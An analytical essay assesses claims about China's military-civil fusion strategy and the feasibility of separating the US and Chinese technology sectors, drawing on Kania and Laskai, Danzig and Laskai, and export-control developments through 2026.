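Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies in China must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim three months later, and the investor Peter Thiel wrote that a constitutional amendment required all research done in China to be shared with the military.

Thiel had apparently confused the Communist Party's charter with the state constitution. In October 2017 the party revised its charter, which binds only party members, and included fusion in a list of seven strategies for them to carry out. The state constitution, which binds everyone, contains no such duty.

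The ordinary statutes are less clear. The National Defence Law of 1997 provides for punishing anyone who unlawfully refuses to perform defence obligations, and the National Security Law of 2015 requires companies to safeguard national security, including economic and technological security. Kania and Laskai conceded that an official could stretch such provisions to demand help with weapons research, but they found no statute that requires companies to take part in fusion or sets up a system for taking their technology. They noted that the legislature had put a law to promote fusion on its agenda by 2012 and had a draft by late 2018, but made little progress after that. Chinese experts described the lack of such a law as an obstacle to fusion.

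The lack of a law is weaker evidence than it seems that companies were free to refuse military work. Some of the unsettled issues were intellectual property and the terms on which companies and arms makers would exchange technology, so the missing law shows that companies lacked protection if they did work with the military.

Kania and Laskai didn't claim that companies were free to refuse official demands. The party-state doesn't need a statute to compel them, because a Chinese company has far less chance than an American one of stopping a demand in court or by going to the press. Pence was wrong about the law but nearly right about what could happen to any one company. An American firm deciding whether to show a sensitive design to a Chinese partner has good reason to consider that possibility. Estimating how much technology reaches the PLA also requires knowing how often officials use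 this power and whether it works.

Kania and Laskai thought coercing companies worked badly. Officials can seize a particular invention, but a modern weapon needs thousands of parts from many suppliers who keep improving them. The American F-35 fighter, for example, has nearly 1,900 suppliers. Threats can't produce that sort of cooperation, so the government relied mostly on incentives.

Companies have also resisted government requests for data. When the Cyberspace Administration asked Didi for user data, the ride-hailing company hesitated, then provided it on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for its credit-scoring programme. These cases involve civilian regulators, and a company might well find it harder to stall the army. They also date from before the worst of the crackdown on technology companies, which reached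 both Alibaba and Didi within months of the report's publication. The official grounds were unrelated to military work, but the crackdown gave companies less reason to think they could safely resist such requests.

The law has since moved somewhat closer to Pence's description. In August 2026 the legislature revised the National Defence Mobilization Law, which Kania and Laskai hadn't discussed. The original had let the state requisition private property since 2010, and the revision adds powers of expropriation, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. Samantha Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, found that the drafters wanted AI developers and cybersecurity firms, among others, to support mobilization efficiently. The law governs the country's move from peace to war, so it doesn't oblige a company to do weapons research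 in ordinary times. But its triggers are broad and include threats to China's "development interests" (Datenna, *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law*, 2026).

### How many companies take part

The U.S. State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* called the "elimination of barriers" between the civilian and military sectors a key part of the strategy. If those barriers were already gone, any work with a Chinese partner could end up helping the PLA. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar point about Google's work in China. Kania and Laskai responded with the few figures they could find.

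| Measure | Figure | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms with the certificate for weapons research and production, early 2016 | about 1,000, some 300 more than in 2010 | only some military suppliers need one; new certificates rose sharply during 2016 |
| Private firms with the permit to manufacture military equipment, about 2018 | 2,300 | almost certainly overlaps with the first group |
| Share of private high-tech firms in defence work, 2019 | 2 per cent, against under 1 per cent in 2010 | estimates by Chinese experts; mainly auxiliary roles |

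Kania and Laskai called the rise from under 1 to 2 per cent marginal progress. That seems a little harsh, because the share at least doubled while the number of high-tech firms was growing. The share also doesn't show which companies are included. The 2 per cent could be mostly bolt makers, or it could include the country's best computer vision firms.

The licensing rules give some reason to think the leading companies were mostly outside military-civil fusion. A licence can cost up to a million yuan and take years to get, and firms with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong, can't have one. The security company Qihoo 360 left the American stock market, apparently in part to qualify as purely domestic. Companies like Alibaba and Tencent had foreign shareholders and customers abroad, so visible work for the PLA could cost them more than it earned.

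But a company can help the military without being counted in the licence figures. Baidu had a joint laboratory with a state defence conglomerate that reportedly worked on AI for command and control, and Huawei staff had done research with a PLA university. Universities are a bigger problem for the argument because, by Kania and Laskai's own account, several hundred of them took military funding, taught military students or did defence research. The case against the fourth myth is therefore weakest for students and researchers, the group Washington covered when it acted on that myth in the visa proclamation.

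### Rockets and satellites

Laskai's detailed example of fusion was commercial space, the subject of his April 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, titled "Building China's SpaceX". Chinese experts were making the same comparison. After SpaceX launched its Falcon Heavy rocket in February 2018, analysts at a state aerospace academy wrote that the failure to draw on resources outside the state system was holding back China's space industry. Kania and Laskai later counted rockets and small satellites among the few fields in which fusion had already produced results. One of their examples was ADASpace, a start-up that builds satellites with AI on board.

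The commission expressed more alarm in its own 2019 report, which found that state-backed financing had already helped China undercut some foreign launch and satellite providers. Cavossa (2025) quoted that finding in *USCC Testimony* and told the commission that China had made significant progress since. Michael Kuiken, who co-chaired the hearing, said China was following the same "proven playbook" as in semiconductors, solar panels and batteries (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 3 2025 Hearing Transcript* (2025)).

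Cavossa was speaking for an American industry group whose members compete with China, and the first achievement he listed was Tiangong, the government's space station. So his testimony is good evidence that China has advanced in space but weaker evidence that private companies were the reason. Space is also an unusually easy case for fusion. Governments buy a large share of the world's launches and satellites, so a rocket start-up wants the state as a customer, while a company that makes a shopping app can do well without it.

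### The proposal and Weinstein's reply

Kania and Laskai set out their policy most fully in the Defense One article *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths*. They wanted Washington to punish specific conduct, such as stealing intellectual property, rather than attack fusion itself, which only invited charges of hypocrisy. They also wanted it to define unacceptable behaviour clearly enough for Chinese companies to know in advance what would be punished. Companies that wanted to enter the American market would have to show that they were clean. Those with transparent ownership, an accountable board and a record of avoiding party-building could get faster approval to invest, while a party secretary or evidence of military work would bring closer scrutiny. Kania and Laskai hoped this approach would divide Beijing from its technology companies,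 and offered it as an alternative to indiscriminate decoupling, which would leave those companies with only the state to turn to.

Emily Weinstein of CSET answered them in *Foreign Policy*. Her article, *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, opens by citing a Reuters report that BGI, the world's largest genomics company, was working with the Chinese military. She argued that what China can already do matters more than how far it is from its goal, and that if an incomplete strategy can achieve this much, a complete one could be catastrophic.

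The two sides were partly measuring different things. The point about BGI is a good one, because the world's largest genomics company counts as just one firm among thousands in Kania and Laskai's percentages. But a few striking cases can't show how widespread the practice is, and the visa policy and the attempted TikTok ban both depended on assumptions about how widespread it was.

Weinstein also rejected the parallel with the United States, though the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Kania and Laskai were comparing methods, such as prize contests and outreach offices, and these are similar in the two countries. They had themselves written that China lacks the most important part of the American model, the rule of law, which lets a company work with the government without fear of losing its technology. It also lets a company refuse, as Google did when it withdrew from Project Maven,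 a Pentagon AI programme, and went on bidding for other defence work. Weinstein quoted a former CIA official as saying that Tencent doesn't take its orders from the security services but does help when they ask. That fits Kania and Laskai's picture of occasional compulsion, but it weakens their proposal, because a company with a clean record could still get such a request later.

Later assessments have mostly favoured Weinstein on how much fusion matters. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 4 Section 2 Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) found rapid progress in military AI that drew on commercial advances. Kania moved partly towards the same view. She told the commission in *Elsa Kania Testimony* (2023) that fusion was unlikely ever to be seamless but was a "critical enabler" of China's military rise, and that the PLA kept exceeding expectations. Sam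 Bresnick and Cole McFaul, also in *Foreign Policy*, wrote that China was rapidly bringing civilian innovation into its forces (CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025)). These assessments are consistent with the claim that fusion was incomplete in 2021, but incompleteness has turned out to be less reassuring than the CNAS report made it sound.

### After Beijing dropped the term

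In 2021 Kania and Laskai wrote that many institutions doing military work were fairly easy to identify because they often advertised it, but that was already changing. Martinson, in a 2026 article for *The Diplomat* that QOSHE reposted as *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found that Xi seems to have last used the term "military-civil fusion" in public in 2019, and that the national five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 do not mention it. The party charter kept the term, though, and provincial fusion commissions were still at work as recently as 2025. A laboratory in Qingdao that the navy's submarine academy had helped to found dropped the term from its name and continued the same research.

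Martinson calls this concealment. He also writes that fusion requires companies to support the military, but he cites no law that requires this. His evidence that the work continues is persuasive, but the government hasn't hidden all of it. The 2026 plan has a section on an "Integrated National Strategic System and Capabilities", which the Jamestown Foundation's *Contract Manufacturing and Technology Transfer Risks* interprets as a broader and faster version of fusion. Xi used nearly the same phrase in his report to the 2017 party congress, when he was still talking openly about fusion.

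The label's disappearance is a serious problem for the proposal to reward companies that stay out of military work. The plan needed American officials to be able to tell which companies were involved, but American pressure gave companies a reason to hide it. Kania and Laskai saw part of this problem, noting that Chinese companies' denials weren't always credible and asking for audits and disclosure of who really owns a company. But an ownership register wouldn't have caught the Qingdao laboratory, which changed only its name. The party-secretary test, meanwhile, would flag some of the companies the policy was supposed to win over, since Laskai had reported in 2018 that Baidu and Tencent both had internal party committees.

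## Whether the US and Chinese technology sectors can be separated

Decoupling means deliberately cutting the trade, research and supply links between the American and Chinese technology sectors. A few months before Kania and Laskai proposed an alternative to it, Laskai had examined the idea with Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy. Their paper, *Symbiosis and Strife* (Danzig and Laskai, 2020), introduced seven papers by specialists in fields such as semiconductors, space and biotechnology, published in the Johns Hopkins APL series *Measure Twice, Cut Once*. The series was meant to work out where more separation was feasible and what it might cost.

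Danzig and Laskai thought each government wanted to depend less on the other in key technologies while keeping the other dependent on it. They called this "a conflict over the terms of interdependence" in a relationship that neither side could end, and thought "decoupling" was the wrong word for it. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, told them that American controls on chipmaking equipment preserve the connection, because a China that can't make advanced chips has to keep buying them.

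This redefinition is too broad because almost any event fits it. A US ban on a sale counts as a fight over terms, and so does a later decision to allow the sale again. The redefinition is informative only if some outcome would count against it, such as both sides cutting their ties in a large sector and neither trying to negotiate to restore them.

### Why they thought separation would fail

Danzig and Laskai started with economic size. The Soviet economy was never half as large as the American one, so the United States could isolate the Soviet Union and outspend it. In 2020 an American arms control envoy was still talking about spending adversaries "into oblivion". By then forecasters expected China's economy to overtake America's within a decade at market exchange rates, and by purchasing power it may already have done so. The argument doesn't depend on the forecast, since a rival with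 an economy well over half the size of America's is already too big to treat like the Soviet Union.

The two economies had also become intertwined over forty years. About 370,000 Chinese citizens were studying at American universities, Apple indirectly employed over three million workers in China, and General Motors sold more cars there than at home. Danzig and Laskai compared the countries to conjoined siblings and wrote that the damage from separating them would be immense, though they admitted that nobody could estimate it with confidence. This premise is weaker than it sounds, because the size of the connections shows that cutting them would do harm, but not that it would do more harm than keeping them.

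Their third premise was that neither country could dominate the world, so they would have to cooperate on some things, above all avoiding war and limiting climate change. They presumed that war was unlikely for at least a decade, partly because Chinese leaders seemed to expect their relative power to grow and so had reason to wait. In a footnote they acknowledged that H. R. McMaster, President Trump's former national security adviser, believed the opposite. He thought the party saw little time to act before the economy weakened and the population aged. Danzig and Laskai replied that McMaster was also writing mainly about conflict short of war. That is fair, but it doesn't answer his point about timing, which matters because dependence on China would be riskier if its leaders were in a hurry.

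The last and best-documented premise was that governments lack good tools for separating the two sectors. Officials sometimes don't know what a restriction will disrupt. Triolo told Danzig and Laskai that when the Trump administration moved to ban the Chinese app WeChat, Commerce Department officials admitted they hadn't understood how much American companies relied on it in China, where it supported $60 billion to $100 billion of their sales. Officials also struggle to separate military technology from civilian. Christine Fox, who wrote the series' paper on AI, compared AI to electricity and arithmetic and wanted to restrict only military applications and data. Danzig and Laskai agreed but thought this would be hard to do in practice.

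Other countries can also make a control ineffective. In the 1990s Congress began regulating satellite exports as munitions, and foreign customers, mainly in Europe, redesigned their satellites to avoid American parts. Chinese students kept out of American universities could go to British, German, Israeli or Singaporean ones. American chip companies were considering adapting to the sanctions on Huawei by redesigning products, moving production abroad or not checking too closely who the final customer was.

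Danzig and Laskai did see some promising new tools. Some drug factories in China run on software that needs updates and data from the United States, so an American company can sell the product without giving away the process. They suggested rewarding companies that keep this control. They also warned that politicians favour research budgets because researchers lobby for them and spending is easy to measure. They thought success would depend more on how fast governments and companies absorb technology. France and Germany both had engines, radios and aircraft in 1940, but Germany used them for blitzkrieg while France built the Maginot Line. Laskai had similarly emphasised the spread of technology over its invention when he compared AI to electrification in 2017.

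They concluded that American strategy should be "incremental and tentative", with limited measures whose effects officials could watch. For example, they favoured screening visiting researchers tied to the Chinese military over cutting student numbers generally. They also thought the world would be safer if both countries felt vulnerable than if either felt secure.

### Two misleading memories of the Cold War

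Many writers had already objected to the phrase "tech cold war". Danzig and Laskai were more interested in why the comparison appealed to both governments.

Americans remember Cold War export controls as successful. The Export Control Act of 1949 set up the country's first peacetime export controls, and a committee of allied governments coordinated restrictions on the Eastern Bloc until the Soviet Union dissolved. But the United States came out of the Second World War with half the world's economic output, and it had few commercial ties with the Soviet Union to lose.

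China has lost foreign technical help before and managed without it. After its split with Moscow, which Danzig and Laskai date to 1959, Soviet advisers left and China's atomic bomb programme stopped. China then built the bomb itself, along with a hydrogen bomb and a satellite, and leaders still invoke "two bombs, one satellite" when they urge engineers towards self-reliance. The same ideal also contributed to the disastrous Great Leap Forward, which gets less attention in party lore. The bomb programme is a poor guide to making chips, because a state can build a few bombs at any price, while a chipmaker has to produce millions of good chips cheaply and then repeat that with a better design.

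China has usually accepted foreign technology while pursuing self-reliance. Danzig and Laskai described a "Houdini-like escape act" in which China temporarily accepts more dependence in order to end it later. In high-speed rail, German, Canadian and Japanese suppliers signed contracts that required them to transfer technology along with trains. China later largely shut them out of its market and competed with them abroad. This is a problem for Danzig and Laskai's own advice, because if China is using its ties to American technology to end its dependence on it, American patience may only give China more time to do so.

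### Four industries

Space is the clearest case of successful separation. Matthew Daniels found that the two countries' space programmes had been sharply disconnected for two decades and that America was likely to keep its lead. He also thought the policy was unlikely to hold China back much, and that it made work with allies more expensive. The separation was stable but gave Washington little control over what China built. Because governments were such large customers, the two programmes could grow apart without much commercial pressure to reconnect.

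Triolo expected the two countries' telecommunications sectors to separate almost completely, and thought rival national standards could return within five years. Both governments had a strong motive to separate, because whoever controls a network can spy on its users or cut them off. Danzig and Laskai pointed to ties that would remain. Qualcomm relied on China for over half its net revenue, and Ericsson and Nokia, the Western alternatives to Huawei, made some of their 5G equipment there. The US government had even relaxed its rules so that American companies could sit on standards committees with Huawei.

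The US and Chinese semiconductor industries depended on each other. About 85 per cent of the chips China used came from abroad, and American chip companies earned a third of their revenue in China, which helped pay for their research. Douglas Fuller predicted that sanctions would weaken Huawei but not drive it out of telecommunications, and Huawei's later growth in AI chips suggests he was right about its resilience. The interdependence argument fits SMIC less well. In 2020 the Chinese chipmaker's executives suggested they would stop supplying Huawei because they needed American equipment. SMIC now makes Huawei's AI chips, after US restrictions on SMIC itself left it with much less to lose.

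Rob Carlson and Rik Wehbring's findings on biotechnology contradict Danzig and Laskai more directly. The United States relied on China for about 75 per cent of its active pharmaceutical ingredients, while China relied on foreign basic research. Carlson and Wehbring expected decoupling to be painful for both at first but thought America could replace factories more easily than China could replace a research system. They found no absolute barrier to reducing contact to near zero, though it would take money and time. If they are right, "cannot be decoupled" means only that neither side has been willing to spend that money and time.

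### Espionage as a limit on any policy

Refusing to sell a technology doesn't prevent its theft. Laskai had worked on this problem at CFR with Adam Segal, who directs its programme on digital policy. Their paper *A New Old Threat* describes how Barack Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 not to conduct or support hacking for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye counted sixty network compromises in February 2013 by the Chinese groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016. By 2018 several firms were reporting new attacks on American companies.

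Segal and Laskai offered two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop the theft, and simply moved the work from easily detected army hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it kept the agreement until American tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain from doing so. Which explanation is right matters for decoupling, because the second implies that a good relationship restrains theft that a worse one would encourage. The first looks somewhat stronger, since attacks began to fall before the agreement.

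They wanted Washington to join its allies in blaming and punishing hackers, to sanction companies that profit from stolen technology, and to help small firms in fields like AI defend themselves. Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, told Congress's China commission that the two governments still disagreed about whether industrial cyber espionage was legitimate. Besides hacking, ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration, which export controls alone can't stop.

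### The case for going further

Aspen Institute's *CTRL ALT DEL* (2022) contains an argument for decoupling. The argument is that the US can no longer reasonably hope to cooperate with Xi's China, and should separate gradually so that hesitant partners such as Japan and Australia can coordinate their own separation with it. Danzig and Laskai also favoured gradual steps, but without a fixed end goal. Coordination is a reasonable answer to their satellite example, though it depends on allies agreeing.

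Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, has argued that gaps in export controls are a reason to broaden them. He told Congress that rules on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). His bill to cover remote access has passed the House. Tellis (2019) took a middle position, recommending targeted decoupling, mainly to protect American defence capabilities, because a complete rupture would fracture global trade.

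### Controls and counter-controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, Washington restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. Danzig and Laskai had seen no inclination in Washington to restrict the chips China bought from abroad, but within two years they were proved wrong about the most advanced ones. Fox had come closer to the eventual policy, calling it sensible to limit China's access to some high-end chips and keep control of the tools for making them.

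China responded in 2024 by barring most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Wang (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. It added rare-earth controls in April 2025 and widened them that October, weeks after Washington extended some of its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and both governments paused their newest measures for a year. They have since extended those pauses to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

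| Paused measure | Introduced | Pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on affiliates of listed companies | September 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 2024 | January 27, 2027 |

These matching pauses are good evidence that the two governments were bargaining over terms. They also support the premise that China has more power to resist than the Soviet Union had, although its leverage came more from particular minerals than from the size of its economy. Rare earths aren't among Danzig and Laskai's examples. Beijing, too, has kept a licensing requirement in place. It also suspended a ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, but exporters must still apply for a licence, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S.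 entities* (2026) reports.

The claim that the US and Chinese technology sectors can't be separated is hardest to defend for advanced AI chips. In January 2026 Washington agreed to consider sales of chips such as the H200 under conditions published in the Federal Register, which capped shipments of each product to China at half of what American customers received. By July a US official reported only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Direct trade had nearly stopped, partly because Beijing was rationing purchases, which was a departure from the Houdini strategy.

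Part of the connection between the two sectors had moved to third countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. In November 2026 Washington began requiring licences for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. It also required licences for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies that file reports.

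The premise about partnership has weaker support. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. This shows Trump weighing a technology measure against the whole relationship, as Danzig and Laskai had urged. But protecting a truce is much weaker evidence of partnership than working together on climate change would be.

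Their doubts about the tools have held up best. Washington took four years to close the rental loophole, and the agency responsible announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a CFR fellow, took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end". Such delays also count against incremental policy, because each partial measure gave Chinese companies time to find the next workaround. The new rule exempts recommendation systems like those of online shops, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Officials will therefore have to distinguish a data centre that ranks products for shoppers from one that trains a language model on the same chips.
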